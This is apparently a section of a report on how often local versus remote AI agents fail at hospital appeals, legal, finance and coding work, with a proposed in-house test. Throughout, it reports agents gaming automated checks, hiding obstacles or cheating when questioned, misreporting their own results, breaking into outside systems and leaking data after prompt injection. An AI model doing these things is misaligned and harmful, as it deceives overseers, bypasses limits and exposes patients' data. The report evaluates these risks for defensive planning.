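In 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released that November, at about 54 minutes, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Awan and Raza estimate that a doctor spends 25 minutes on a letter to an insurer. For a task of that length, Ord's formula gives success rates of 73% for Kimi and 88% for GPT-5. But METR estimates that GPT-5 succeeded on only 80% of tasks that long, so the formula was too optimistic for short tasks, some of which are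 simply hard. Both models are now obsolete, and METR's tasks are mostly software work, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often agents fail at appeals in late 2026.

Agents that can read each other's work may also fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The tasks had automated checks that an agent could pass by cheating. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Labelling the cheat as rejected reduced cheating, but 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

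A hospital creates the same conditions if it lets its agent consult a folder of past appeals. One letter that got through with an invented justification could become the template for many later ones. A test in which every run starts with an empty folder would then underestimate the failure rate.

### Results on office and professional work

Recent tests of agents on office work give very different success rates, largely because they set different standards. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, reports that MIT researchers judged most of the AI's output on workplace tasks to be "minimally sufficient". The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents complete paid projects from freelance platforms to a professional standard. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in late 2025, and the rate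 was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Stronger models have come out since.

Agents have particular trouble with long tasks, as the step formulas predict. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test with an overall success rate of 26.2%. In that test, an agent might answer a single finance question correctly but then fail to carry the answer through to a finished report.

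Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work and graded them as it would an employee. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

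Epoch AI published a second round with newer models on 17 November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's capability index.

The standard is demanding because one missed requirement is enough to fail. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 95% of the time would produce fully acceptable work only about 60% of the time. The choice of tasks also matters. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task before the October results came out because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that work. A test that loses its easiest tasks will keep showing that no model passes. Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. This is encouraging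 for appeals, since an insurer's policy spells out much of what the letter must prove.

These results provide little evidence about how local models compare with remote ones. The tests described earlier that include both had mixed results. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on command-line tasks, but an older Kimi model trailed an older Claude model on denied insurance claims.

Rankings can also differ between professions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A law firm could look up the legal results, but the 11 fields don't include hospital administration.

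### Cheating on tasks

Many tests count a task as done when an automatic check accepts the result. Agents sometimes pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. For example, the insurer's website might not accept an appeal form until the agent uploads proof that the second drug failed. An agent could upload an unrelated blood test to get the form through, but the appeal would later fail.

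In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

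| Models | Type | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open-weight | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The two worst models are closed, so keeping the weights private does not in itself make a model behave well. Closed models differ widely, even within one company. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating considerably from one model to the next. All four open-weight models still did worse than the best closed ones. A hospital that can use any remote model can choose one that cheated in at most 4.1% of runs, while the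 best open-weight model cheated in 16.6%.

The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank against nearby models means little, but the gap between it and the open-weight models is much wider than this range. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. The comparison includes only four open-weight models, so a hospital cannot assume that the 27-billion-parameter model on its workstation falls within their range.

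Cheating can inflate a success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the test's own files. Warnings against cheating helped, and the strictest one cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. It is worth forbidding invented evidence in the appeals agent's instructions, but the hospital still has to check the letters.

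An earlier check by NIST, the US standards agency, found far less cheating in logs from another cybersecurity benchmark. In three cases GPT-5 solved a task with an answer it had found online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. NIST found no such cases for the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, or for Anthropic's models. Its check covered answers found online, while Kouremetis also counted other kinds of cheating. A model that never looked up an answer in one test may therefore still cheat differently in another.

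*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests thirteen models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on tasks with shortcuts closer to those in office work. The models must carry out a series of tool operations in which they could skip a verification step or tamper with the code that scores them. Some tasks stand alone and others form chains, so chain length can serve as a proxy for the length of a job. The obvious shortcut for an appeals agent would be to say it had checked the insurer's current policy when it had used an old copy.

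Britain's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search the full record of each test run for forbidden actions. It found attempted cheating in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. The models often left out the cheating when testers questioned them afterwards, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check.

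Agents can also fail through prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains hidden instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. In Gray Swan's tests, the open-weight models were much more vulnerable to these attacks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

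If the attacks were independent, each one would have about a 7% chance of succeeding against Kimi and less than a 0.2% chance against Gemini. Few people would bother to attack an agent handling an insurance appeal, but a law firm's agent reads documents from the opposing side, which may have a motive to attack it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that companies that host an open-weight model themselves will want to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

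### Testing both agents on the institution's own work

The published tests don't answer the hospital's question, so it has to run its own. It can start with a quick trial. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how researcher Anson Ho picked three of his own work tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI to do it unaided. The models failed all three. An afternoon of similar trials would show the hospital whether either agent is close to usable, and would reveal faults in the harness before they spoil a larger test.

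For the full test, the hospital should draw about 200 appeals at random from recent months, which is ten days' work at 20 a day. Staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose memorable ones, which makes the result a poor measure of ordinary work. If rare types matter, such as appeals for children, the hospital can add extra cases of those types and report them separately.

Testing the remote model on real clinic notes would expose them before anyone has decided that this is acceptable, so the hospital can give both agents copies with names and other identifying details replaced. Editing the notes may make the cases easier or harder, so the local agent should also run on the originals. If its success rate is the same on both sets, the edited copies are probably a fair test.

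The hospital should write down what counts as success before anyone sees a result. An appeal might count as a success only if it names both failed drugs with the correct dates, quotes the current version of the insurer's policy, includes every required form and makes no medical claim that the notes do not support. Payment by the insurer is a poor measure of success because insurers reject some good letters and accept some bad ones.

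Both agents then work through the same appeals in a copy of the hospital's systems, where mistakes do no harm. They need the same harness, instructions and tools, and the local model must run in the compressed form that the hospital intends to use. Technicians should reset everything between runs so that no agent can read an earlier attempt. Running each appeal three to five times shows whether an agent fails on the same cases every time or at random. Random failures are easier to catch, because running the agent twice and comparing the letters will reveal many of them.

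People who know appeals should grade the letters without knowing which model wrote them, so the hospital removes model names, puts the letters in one format and shuffles them. Having two graders independently score a shared sample can show how much the results depend on the grader. The hospital also mixes in letters that staff wrote for the same cases, to measure a human failure rate. Without that rate, it may hold the agents to a standard that its own staff do not meet.

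### A worked comparison

Suppose the test gives these results for 200 appeals, with one run per agent.

| | Local agent succeeds | Local agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote agent succeeds | 136 | 24 |
| Remote agent fails | 8 | 32 |

The remote agent succeeds on 160 appeals (80%) and the local one on 144 (72%), a gap of 8 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two results on the same cases, shows whether chance could explain it. The 168 appeals on which both agents succeeded or both failed do not favour either agent, so the test uses only the 32 on which they differed. If the agents were equally good, each of the 32 would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the expected split would be 16 to 16. The actual split is 24 to 8, which gives

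(24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 8

If the agents were equally good, a value this large would occur about 5 times in 1,000 (*p* ≈ 0.005). An exact calculation, which treats the 32 appeals as coin tosses, gives 0.007.

Based on the test, the remote agent is very likely better, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 13.4 percentage points. For a hospital with 5,000 appeals a year, that means between 130 and 670 extra failures with the local agent, with 400 as the best estimate.

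Testing both agents on the same appeals makes a difference between them much easier to detect. If each agent had worked on its own set of 200 appeals, with the same percentages, *p* would have been about 0.06, and the hospital could not have ruled out chance as confidently. Fewer appeals would also weaken the evidence. With 50 appeals and the same proportions, the agents would differ on eight, split 6 to 2, and the exact *p* would be 0.29.

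Running 200 appeals three times still gives 200 separate cases, not 600, because an agent that fails an appeal once is likely to fail it again. The hospital can calculate each agent's success rate on each appeal, subtract one rate from the other and test whether the 200 differences average zero.

### Counting silent errors

A silent error is a failure that nobody notices before the result is used. If an agent reports that it cannot find the clinic notes and stops, a member of staff takes over and the patient loses little. But if it sends a well-written letter that names the wrong drug, the first person to notice may be the insurer. A single failure rate combines both kinds of failure.

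In an example Hong and colleagues give from Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone reading only the report would have had no reason to doubt it. Checking only outcomes would likewise have missed the procedural violations in Vasudevan and colleagues' simulations.

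Developers have started to test for one kind of silent error, in which an agent does not mention an obstacle that blocked its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this error, which it calls "blocker deception". When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it said that in two tests the new models left out obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The new models scored about the same or better on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so a hospital that upgrades to a stronger remote model should measure silent errors again.

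To count them, the hospital needs two rounds of checking. In the first, the usual reviewer reads each letter in the normal time and approves it or sends it back. In the second, an experienced colleague compares every approved letter with the full file and the log of the agent's steps. An approved letter that fails the second check contains a silent error. The results might look like this for the 200 appeals above.

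| Outcome | Remote agent | Local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 144 |
| Agent reports that it could not finish | 12 | 14 |
| Reviewer catches the error | 18 | 20 |
| Silent error | 10 | 22 |

In this invented case, the local agent fails 40% more often than the remote one (56 appeals against 40), but its silent errors are more than twice as common, at 11% of appeals against 5%. If the local agent had given up and reported it in all 16 extra failures, the two agents would have made the same number of silent errors, and the hospital would mainly have lost staff time.

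The reviewer's performance affects these numbers, and it may get worse as staff come to trust the agent. The hospital can measure it by slipping letters with known mistakes into the pile. If the reviewer catches 30 of 40, they miss about a quarter of the errors. Repeating the test after six months would show whether the reviewer has become less attentive.

If the second check finds no silent errors in 200 appeals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases), or 75 appeals a year. A hospital that needs a tighter limit has to keep checking a random sample of letters after the agent goes into use.

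The hospital should also repeat the comparison when either agent changes. A local model changes only when the hospital's technicians replace it or alter its settings, so its test results remain valid as long as the work stays the same. A provider can update or withdraw a remote model on its own schedule, and the hospital may then have to rerun the 200 appeals before relying on the new version.

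## What the extra errors cost

In the invented test of 200 appeals, the local agent failed 16 more times than the remote one, and 12 of the extra failures were silent errors. The harm they do depends on when someone notices them and whether anyone can still undo it.

| Kind of error | In the appeal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Caught and redone | A reviewer sees the wrong drug name and rewrites the letter | Staff, in time |
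| Silent, caught late | The insurer points out a missing form, and the hospital files again | The patient, who waits longer and may miss a deadline |
| Silent, never caught | The insurer refuses, and everyone assumes the case was weak | The patient, who pays or goes without the drug |
| Irreversible | The agent sends the clinic notes to the wrong office | The patient, even if someone notices at once |

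The share of failures that nobody notices can matter more than the failure rate. Suppose one agent fails on 20% of the hospital's 5,000 yearly appeals, but the agent itself or a reviewer flags 90% of those failures. A second agent fails on only 10%, but half of its failures go out unnoticed. The first leaves staff 900 letters to redo, about 375 hours' work at 25 minutes each, and 100 faulty appeals reach insurers. The second leaves 250 letters to redo, and 250 faulty appeals reach insurers. Using the second agent saves the hospital about 270 hours, but 150 more patients have a faulty appeal filed for them.

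Noticing an error quickly helps much less when the error can't be undone. A backup may restore a deleted record and a bank may recall a payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a psychiatric history they have read. Whichever model it uses, the hospital can have the agent prepare irreversible actions and a person carry them out.

### Clinical advice and records

The most detailed evidence on severity comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten harmless variations of each case, such as an extra item in the medical history, for a total of 1,100 cases. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm.

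Following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. A missing test is harder for a reviewer to spot than a wrong dose, because the reviewer has to know the case well enough to realize the test is needed.

Wu and colleagues mainly compared general-purpose models with clinical tools that look up medical references, and the clinical tools did better. They did not report a severe-harm rate for open-weight models as a group. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from bad advice separately from harm from missing advice, with higher scores being worse. On bad advice, GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 and Claude Opus 0.16, while the open-weight models DeepSeek and Llama 4 scored 0.48 and 0.60. The two closed models did much worse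 on missing advice, at 1.13 and 0.79, so a test of bad advice alone would have made them seem safer than they were.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, found the opposite pattern. Open-weight models had "hard failures" in 4.2 to 7.7% of cases, compared with 20.6 to 20.9% for the more aggressive closed models. The open-weight models gave more cautious advice, which was less decisive but led to fewer of the worst mistakes. Error rates also vary widely among closed models. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the share of responses with unsafe advice or an unsafe omission was 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47.5% for GPT-5.4 and 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

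No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have run a local model and a frontier model on the same patient records and graded how serious each model's errors were. The hospital-administration tests described earlier count failures but do not grade their severity. A hospital that runs its own test can measure severity by having its graders mark each failed letter as harmless, costly or dangerous.

### Legal research and drafting

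A better comparison comes from law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions written by practising American lawyers, who spent about four hours on each. The models could search the web and a case-law database. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement on the lawyers' list, about nine on average, and every source it cited passed a check. An AI model graded the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of items, slightly more often than the lawyers themselves did (83.4%).

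| Model | Type | Fully correct | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 42.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.0% | 83.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 31.2% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 23.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 15.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | 12.6% | 68.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 are less than 3 points apart on partial credit but nearly 12 points apart on fully correct answers. A lawyer skimming a memo from each would probably find them about equally good, but GLM-5.2's is more likely to lack something the advice depends on. On average across all models, answers to 29.5% of the questions missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, which include the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every requirement but cited a source that did not exist at the given address or was not what the answer said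 it was.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard for the same test, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 5 November with 55.8%. GLM 5.3, from the same family as GLM-5.2, scored 49.0%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's lead over GLM 5.3 is 14 of the benchmark's 208 test questions.

The GLM models need a large server. A law firm with one data-centre processor would have to use a smaller model, and the results are much worse. On simulated legal work in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), GPT-5.2 completed 85.7% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79.9%, and gpt-oss-120b completed 9.7%. The descriptions of 37 software tools and the case law that gpt-oss-120b found did not fit in its context, and it invented matter IDs, the numbers a firm uses to identify a client's case. If an agent files a document under an invented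 number, the firm loses the document, or discloses it if the number happens to belong to another client. Newer small models accept longer contexts, and the firm could also give the agent fewer tools.

Training for legal work can help small models too. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) measures invented or unfaithful statements by legal agents. Closed frontier models beat the largest open ones on most of its measures, but a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters, trained specially for legal research, beat every general-purpose agent on one of the five. Even the best agent made at least one unfaithful statement in 89% of its runs, so any model's legal work needs checking before it is filed.

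Results may differ outside the United States. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an average accuracy of 0.804 for closed models and 0.716 for open-weight ones, though the two best open-weight models, both from the GLM family, came close to the closed group.

### Finance

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on valuing companies. Each model received three years of a company's accounts and had to build a forecasting workbook and write an investment memo. The researchers first graded professional analysts' workbooks against one another and found that the median pair agreed on only a third of the key figures. They therefore used code to check anything with a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and accepted a range of professional opinion on the rest. They also gave the tasks to 55 people.

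| Who built the workbook | Overall score | Judgment checks passed | Finished workbooks with a structural failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 78% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 73% | 46% |
| Finance students | 43.2 | 45% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (open-weight) | 41.3 | 59% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 38.7 | 54% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 9.3 | 21% | 76% |

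A structural failure makes a workbook unusable. One workbook passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. Software can find such failures, so a bank that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash on its own server can set the harness to reject these workbooks and run the task again. Automatic checks would not close the 19-point gap in judgment between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, because software can't tell whether a growth forecast makes sense for a particular company. The resulting errors would go unflagged.

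*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 101 spreadsheet tasks, the hardest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The best agent passed only 16%. Among the incorrect workbooks from agents based on Claude and GPT, 85% were wrong because the agent had misread the instructions or lacked professional judgment, and 13% because it had made a mistake in building or delivering the workbook. For the other agents, based on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the figures were 52% and 47%. Many building and delivery mistakes are easy to see, such as blank answer cells or error codes. The weaker agents fail more often, but a larger share of their failures is visible, so the gap in silent errors between weaker and stronger agents is probably smaller than the gap in failures.

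The checks that agents build into their own work do not close this gap. In dozens of workbooks, the cell that summarises the error checks could show "OK" even when some of them were broken. In one task, the open-weight Kimi K3 replaced a required ten-year daily model with a monthly approximation. Someone who looked only at the finished statements could easily have missed this.

Neither study measured money lost. People make expensive spreadsheet mistakes too. According to Poeltl and colleagues, Barclays bought 179 more Lehman Brothers assets than it intended in 2008 because of an unclear spreadsheet. Such a purchase is hard to undo, so a bank has good reason not to let any agent, however good, place orders itself.

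### Software and its security flaws

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a true local test. They ran 20 open-weight models on a computing cluster, mostly in compressed form, and compared them with 12 closed models from Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 short programming tasks. One test checked whether the program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a typical flaw. A program that passes the first test but fails the second is a silent error, because the developer sees it working.

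Among the newest large models, the share of such programs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are closed, and the newest large open-weight models fell between them. Small models were often no worse than larger ones from the same family. Qwen3.5-27B, which fits on a workstation, did not differ significantly from a 397-billion-parameter model in its family. But in eight of the nine comparisons where the difference was significant, the small model was less secure.

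The type of flaw also matters. Programs use cryptographic signatures to decide whether a login token is genuine, and a program that checks them badly may let in an impostor. Both closed families got better at writing these checks over time, and no open-weight family made a comparable gain. But some of the newest closed models got worse than their predecessors at preventing memory and arithmetic errors. An institution can test its chosen model on the flaws that would hurt it most.

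An older comparison, *Broken by Default* (2026), gave seven models 500 programming requests each and counted the flaws by severity. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B produced 168 critical flaws, GPT-4o 166 and Claude Haiku 4.5 155, so the choice between an open and a closed model made little difference.

The code an agent starts from can matter more than which model it uses. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), frontier coding agents added features to real C and C++ projects. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower when similar existing code in the project was insecure than when it was secure. A hospital with old, badly written software should expect its agent to copy the old flaws, even if it pays for a frontier model.

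### Court sanctions for invented citations

Courts have produced the longest public record of harm from AI errors. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that relied on content invented by AI, usually fake citations. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026). In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712.

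Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 207 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2025, about four a week, and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, about nine a week. The models improved greatly over the same period, but that has clearly not solved the problem. The increase doesn't show that better models invent more, because more lawyers were using them and judges had learned to look for fakes.

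Penalties vary widely. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports a combined $109,700 in sanctions and costs for one lawyer in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The client lost the case, despite probably never having seen the filing.

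A stronger model would probably have prevented some of these cases. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested how often ten models invent academic references. The averages were 41.3% for open-weight models and 42.3% for closed ones. Closed models ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so choosing a model carefully helps, but simply choosing a closed one doesn't. Search doesn't eliminate errors either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools with built-in search produced false information for 17% to 33% of queries.

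Checking that each cited case exists would have prevented more of them, and a firm can do this with any model. The check sends a public database only the names of published cases, which reveals far less than a client's file. But it doesn't catch real cases that the model has misrepresented. For one British immigration case, Charlotin lists one invented authority and four misrepresented ones. An automatic lookup would have caught only the invented one, and somebody would have had to read the other four.

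There appears to be no comparable public record of errors at hospitals or banks. Courts publish their decisions and opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check citations, but nobody has the same motive to check why an insurer refused an appeal. The lack of known cases in these fields is therefore only weak evidence that errors are rare.

### When an error leaks the data

Some errors expose data directly, as when a prompt injection leads an agent to send out confidential text. In the Gray Swan tests described earlier, open-weight models were much easier to mislead than the best closed model. Other measurements suggest that small models are especially vulnerable.

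- *Silent Egress* (2026) ran Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on a local machine. It sent data out in 88% to 89% of the runs in which it read a malicious page, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages.
- In *The Framing Gap* (2026), attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, 10.0% against GPT-4o mini and 0.0% against the larger GPT-4o.
- *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found xAI's models the most vulnerable, followed by those from Qwen and Meta. Attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon almost never succeeded.

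A model's size only partly explains how easily it is misled. In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to mislead 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, and concludes that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Small closed models can also do badly. *INFUSE* (2026) measured attack success rates of 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was more resistant, but it completed only 52.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% normally.

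These rates come from different attacks, so they can't be compared across studies, and the small models tested are old. The rates still undermine the claim that running an agent locally is enough to make it private. An easily misled local agent that can read outside documents and connect to any address may expose more data than a robust remote model whose provider keeps none.

Limiting the agent's connections matters more here than the choice of model, because the leak in *Silent Egress* requires a connection to the attacker. The limits have to cover email and any form the agent can use to send text. An institution can apply the same limits to an agent that uses a remote model, because that agent's harness also runs on the institution's computers.

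### Harms from more capable agents

More capable agents can also do more damage when they misbehave. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to the news site Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access.

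A 27-billion-parameter model on a hospital workstation would be much less likely to manage any of this. But the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases happened during tests of hacking ability, and nobody asks an appeals agent to attack anything. In Gray Swan's tests on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra and the newest Claude models took forbidden shortcuts much less often than the open-weight models. A frontier agent that cannot log in to the insurer's website is therefore less likely than a weaker one to try something improper, but more likely to succeed if it does.

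The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the agent an account with few permissions and no way to run arbitrary programs. A local agent needs the same limits, because open-weight models are only months behind frontier models in ability. Keeping its own agent local also doesn't protect the hospital from other people's agents, since the organisations that were broken into had not chosen the agents that attacked them. In *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng draws a different lesson from the Hugging Face attack, arguing that open models make cyber defence easier.

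### How much human review catches

Institutions usually answer worries about errors by promising that a person will check the work, but people often accept wrong answers from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. With wrong suggestions, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

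In the invented test of 200 appeals, the local agent made 42 errors that it did not report, and the remote agent made 28. If such a reviewer caught 45.5% of them, about 23 faulty letters from the local agent would go out, compared with 15 from the remote one. Review would narrow the gap from 14 letters to 8, but the local agent would still send out about 50% more. In the test itself, the reviewer caught 18 of the remote agent's 28 errors (64%), leaving 10. To get the local agent down to 10, the reviewer would have to catch 32 of its 42 errors (76%).

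Appeals may be easier to review than mammograms, because the reviewer can compare each date with the clinic notes. But that takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work. Participants who liked AI more also corrected fewer errors. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reviews similar evidence that programmers skip checks and rate AI-written code as more secure than human code when it isn't.

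Wu and colleagues warn that people stop looking for errors when a system is usually right. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every fourth letter stays alert, but one who finds a mistake in every fiftieth may start approving letters unread. Reviewers could then be more likely to miss the remote agent's rarer errors than the local agent's, which would reduce the remote agent's advantage. The hospital can test this by mixing the planted letters described earlier into both agents' output.

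Reviewers also discard good work. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write treatment plans for six cases each, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but the doctors who had it exchanged fewer than two messages with the model per case on average, left out many of its correct recommendations, and scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Had they included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's answers. Two other trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) also found that doctors working with an AI model did not automatically do better than the model alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that another group of physicians became more accurate with AI help but also relied on it when it was wrong.

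How the hospital organises the review therefore matters a lot. The reviewer could write down the two failed drugs and their dates from the notes before opening the letter, so that the agent's version cannot influence them. The harness could link every claim in the letter to the page it came from, to make checking quicker. A second model can also help. Wu and colleagues found that models improved each other's answers more than their own, by 2.6 points on average, but the gain depended on a strong model doing the final review. A hospital that uses only local models can pair two from different makers, though neither will be as strong as the best remote reviewer.

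Review also needs time. An AFP report, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), describes an American lawyer whose clerk found invented quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, filed the new version without reading it, and was fined $1,000 because it still contained errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which two lawyers sent a local colleague a brief with invented citations at the last minute. The errors reached the court, and all three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct.

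## Removing or disguising sensitive text before it is sent

If the local agent makes too many silent errors, the hospital can still use a remote model without sending it the original clinic notes. In a process called redaction, software on the hospital's own computers can remove or replace the details that identify the patient and send only the altered text. Redaction limits the harm from a breach, a court order or a moderator's reading, because each would expose notes about an unnamed person. But the software misses some details, and some patients remain recognisable even when it finds every name and number.

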